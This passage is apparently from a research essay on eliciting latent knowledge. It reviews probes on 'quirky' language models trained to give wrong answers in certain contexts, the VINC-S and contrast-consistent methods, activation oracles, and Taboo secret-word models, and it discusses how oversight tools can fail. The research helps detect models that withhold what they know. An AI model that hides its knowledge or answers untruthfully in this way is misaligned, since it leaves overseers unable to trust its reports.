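The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. Both read the network's final layer. The best method gave these averages (the 0.85 follows from the other figures in its row):

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share recovered |
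|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, all difficulties | Bob, all difficulties | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 89% |
| Alice, easy questions | Bob, hard questions | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 75% |

The often-quoted 89% is the share of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts that the probe recovered when training and testing both included questions of every difficulty. It isn't the share of questions the probe got right. For ELK's combination of harder questions and untruthful answers, the figure is 75%. Neither figure is a PGR in the weak-to-strong sense, because no weak model supplied labels and the floor of the gap isn't a supervisor's accuracy.

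The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. In the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on product reviews and on whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On two datasets, the floor and ceiling were too close for the share to be meaningful. For book authors, one of the two, it was −276%. The best method also reads the network twice, once with each possible answer added to the prompt, at a position that the quirky training didn't cover. Ordinary logistic regression at the end of the prompt recovered 68%.

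### Choosing a layer, and what the probes read

The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when Bob replaced Alice, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance, measured only on held-out questions from Alice's contexts. If the best layer scores 0.90 and chance is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88.

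This rule resembles the penalty on downstream variables, since it prefers information from before the network has determined its output. Its success is some practical support for an idea that fails in the worst case. The rule can be applied without knowing the correct answers in Bob's contexts. A linear probe does so little computation of its own that there's no need to penalize it.

The quirky models also show that a network can be trained to give wrong answers with little loss in what a probe can learn to read from it. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on correct labels directly in Bob's contexts, the final layer gave an AUROC of about 0.862 on hard questions, against 0.867 in Alice's contexts.

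They had used LoRA, which makes only small changes to the weights. When they retrained the full network instead, the best method's share in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%, and the average over all methods from 56% to 53% (excluding the largest model). So more extensive retraining made the hidden knowledge somewhat harder to read but didn't destroy it. A developer who trained for much longer could see a larger effect.

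Probes trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's contexts also gave them in Alice's contexts, where the model itself answered correctly. The network seems to have represented both the true answer and the mistaken one whichever name appeared in the prompt, so a probe's output depends on which answer its training labels match.

In this respect, the test is easier than ELK. The training questions include easy ones on which Alice and Bob disagree, such as whether 23 + 45 = 78. A probe that had learned Bob's rule would get these wrong, so the labels rule out that probe. In ELK's vault example, no training label rules out the human simulator.

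Mallen and colleagues point out another limit. A quirky model switches between a truthful and an untruthful way of answering, and the probe trains on the truthful one. A real model might use a single method that never tracks the truth but gives correct answers wherever people can check. A probe trained on that model's answers to easy questions would have no truthful behaviour to learn from.

### Adding requirements that truth should meet

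If developers can't identify the truth from labels alone, they might add requirements that true answers should meet. Mallen and colleagues tested two largely unsupervised probes of this kind. The better known, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. These probes rarely switched to tracking the model's output, but in the harder test they recovered only 54% of the gap. They were meant to learn from unlabelled hard cases, but training them on all the questions, including hard ones in Bob's contexts, made them worse.

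In 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to improve on them with a method called VINC-S. It looks for a direction w of length 1 in the network's activations that maximizes

wᵀ(α·A_conf + β·A_inv + γ·A_cons + σ·A_sup)w.

Each A is a matrix computed from the activations, and the Greek letters set how much each requirement counts.

- A_conf favours directions along which different statements get very different scores.
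- A_inv favours directions that give paraphrases of a statement the same score.
- A_cons favours directions that give a statement and its negation opposite scores.
- A_sup favours directions that separate labelled true statements from labelled false ones.

The best direction is the main eigenvector of the combined matrix, so a computer can find it exactly and quickly. Contrast consistent search often needs several tries from different starting points. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the team used labelled examples to decide which sign means "true".

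On the quirky models, trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the average AUROC over all layers was:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VINC-S, best settings | 0.648 |
| Difference between the average true and average false activation | 0.630 |
| Confidence and negation consistency only, in equal parts | 0.611 |

These scores are lower than the earlier 0.79 partly because they average over all layers instead of using a well-chosen one. The gain over the simple difference of averages is under 0.02, and the team chose the best settings using the transfer scores, which can only bias the reported results upward. Requiring negation consistency lowered the average score across all layers, and requiring paraphrase invariance helped slightly at most. The team calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

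The VINC-S team thinks that rewarding consistency between paraphrases might work better with more capable models, but a capable human simulator could also answer paraphrases consistently.

### Asking a network's activations a question

A probe answers only the question it was trained on, whereas an ELK reporter should accept any question in ordinary language. Some more recent systems attempt this with a second language model that takes the first model's activations as input, an approach called LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of data and tested them in settings far from that training. Even narrowly trained models often generalized well, and each added type of training data improved the results further.

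*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes the standard recipe for training an activation oracle. It combines conversations about activations, a set of two-way classification tasks, and a task that needs no labeling, in which the oracle sees the activations for a stretch of web text and predicts the words before or after it. In form, an activation oracle is the closest existing system to ELK's reporter, because the network under study stays unchanged and a separate component turns its activations into answers. Unlike ELK's reporter, an oracle doesn't have to use little compute, since it is a whole language model.

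*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also identifies a problem that makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text alone. This "text inversion" is much like the human simulator recovering the video from the predictor and answering from that. In both cases the reporter has access to the network's internal computation but uses it only to recover observations.

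The standard recipe may even encourage this, since predicting the preceding words trains the oracle to reconstruct text. The paper criticizes both that task and the conversational dataset. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, text written by the model under study, and a stronger injection of the activations into the oracle. According to the paper, the largest improvements are likely to come from a better unsupervised task, which nobody has found yet.

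To separate a true oracle from one that inverts text, an experimenter needs questions that the text doesn't answer. One candidate is Taboo, a game in which a player describes a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to play with the secret word "tree". Their oracle identifies both the word and the goal of the game from the model's activations. But an oracle that inverts text might also get the word right, because the hints are meant to let a listener guess it. It would be stronger evidence if the oracle could name the word from activations on text that comes before any hint.

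In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) looked for the secret word in a Taboo model without training a second language model to answer questions. Their tools included the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding layer to activations from earlier layers to see which words they favour, and the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features. Strategies built on these tools were effective at recovering the word. They call the work a proof of concept and suggest testing the tools on more complex models.

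The logit lens uses the layer that turns a model's activations into word predictions, and the weak-to-strong experiment replaces that layer with a two-class head. An experimenter could keep a copy of the old layer, but the activations may no longer work with it after retraining.

Another design puts the reporter inside the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona in the same network, which can use the network's internal states when it answers. The paper cites evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do. This design is closer than a separate oracle to ELK's picture, in which two outputs share one computation. But a persona with access to everything the network computes would be harder to restrict to upstream variables than a probe on one layer.

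| System | What turns activations into answers | Form of answer | Main source of the hidden knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong student | The retrained network itself | One of two classes | Pretraining |
| Probe on a quirky model | A linear classifier | A score for one question | Pretraining and Alice's correct labels |
| Logit lens on a Taboo model | The model's own output layer | Single words | Training on hints |
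| Activation oracle | A second language model | Ordinary language | Whatever the network under study has learned |
| ELK reporter | A head that shares the predictor's computation | Ordinary language | Learning to predict observations |

### Planted secrets and knowledge gained by predicting

Researchers knew the hidden answer in the quirky and Taboo models in advance. The important question for ELK is whether the network holds that knowledge in the way a predictor would hold knowledge of tampering. By Christiano and colleagues' test, the knowledge should help the network do its own task better.

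Some quirky models seem to meet this condition. The model needs the true sum to follow Bob's rule for addition, because Bob's answer is the true sum with its first digit raised by one. Similarly, a predictor has to track the doctoring to forecast doctored footage. Other quirky models don't need the truth to give Bob's answers. A model can judge a review by whether it contains a positive word without using what the reviewer thought, so its information about the real sentiment comes from other training.

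The best method recovered between 49% and 88% of the gap on the five arithmetic tasks, where Bob's answer depended on the truth, and 92% on reviews. If that dependence made the truth easier to read, the arithmetic tasks should have given the best results. The tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it gives no reason to think that knowledge is easier to elicit when the model is using it.

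Mallen and colleagues also tested whether the direction that a probe reads affects what the model says. They reflected each activation h in that direction,

h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w,

where μ is the average activation, w is the probe's direction with length 1, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. If w is (1, 0) and μ is (1, 0), then h = (3, 2) becomes (−1, 2). The activation was 2 above the average in that direction and is now 2 below it.

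They then checked how far the model still gave Bob's answers in his contexts. Reflecting activations along the direction between the average true and average false activation changed the answers far more than reflecting them along the directions found by logistic regression. But in the middle layers, where that probe was most reliable, the effect was relatively small. So a probe can track the truth well in layers where changing what it reads has little effect on the output. Such a probe is still useful, but the experiment doesn't show that the model used what the probe reads to produce its answers.

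The secret word in Cywiński and colleagues' Taboo model comes closer to knowledge gained by predicting. The word appears in neither the model's training data nor its prompt, so the model had to infer it from hints, and representing the word internally should help it produce more hints. But the secret is a single word that people already use and that stays the same across conversations, whereas the facts about the vault change with every plan and the predictor may represent them in concepts that people lack.

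Mallen and colleagues warn that their fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the network's natural structure, and that the planted knowledge didn't have to compete for space with large amounts of other knowledge. They consider it implausible that a network represents what every persona believes in every context. Knowledge that a predictor picked up among millions of other facts could be harder to find than Alice's.

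The measurement tampering benchmark would allow a closer test. Its networks learn to predict measurements, and nobody trains them to hide whether the diamond is still there. A researcher could train an oracle on the activations for programs that can't produce false measurements, then ask it in ordinary language about programs that can. To check for text inversion, the researcher could give the text of each program, without the activations, to a second model of the same size. If the oracle did no better than this model, its answers would not be evidence of what the predictor had computed.
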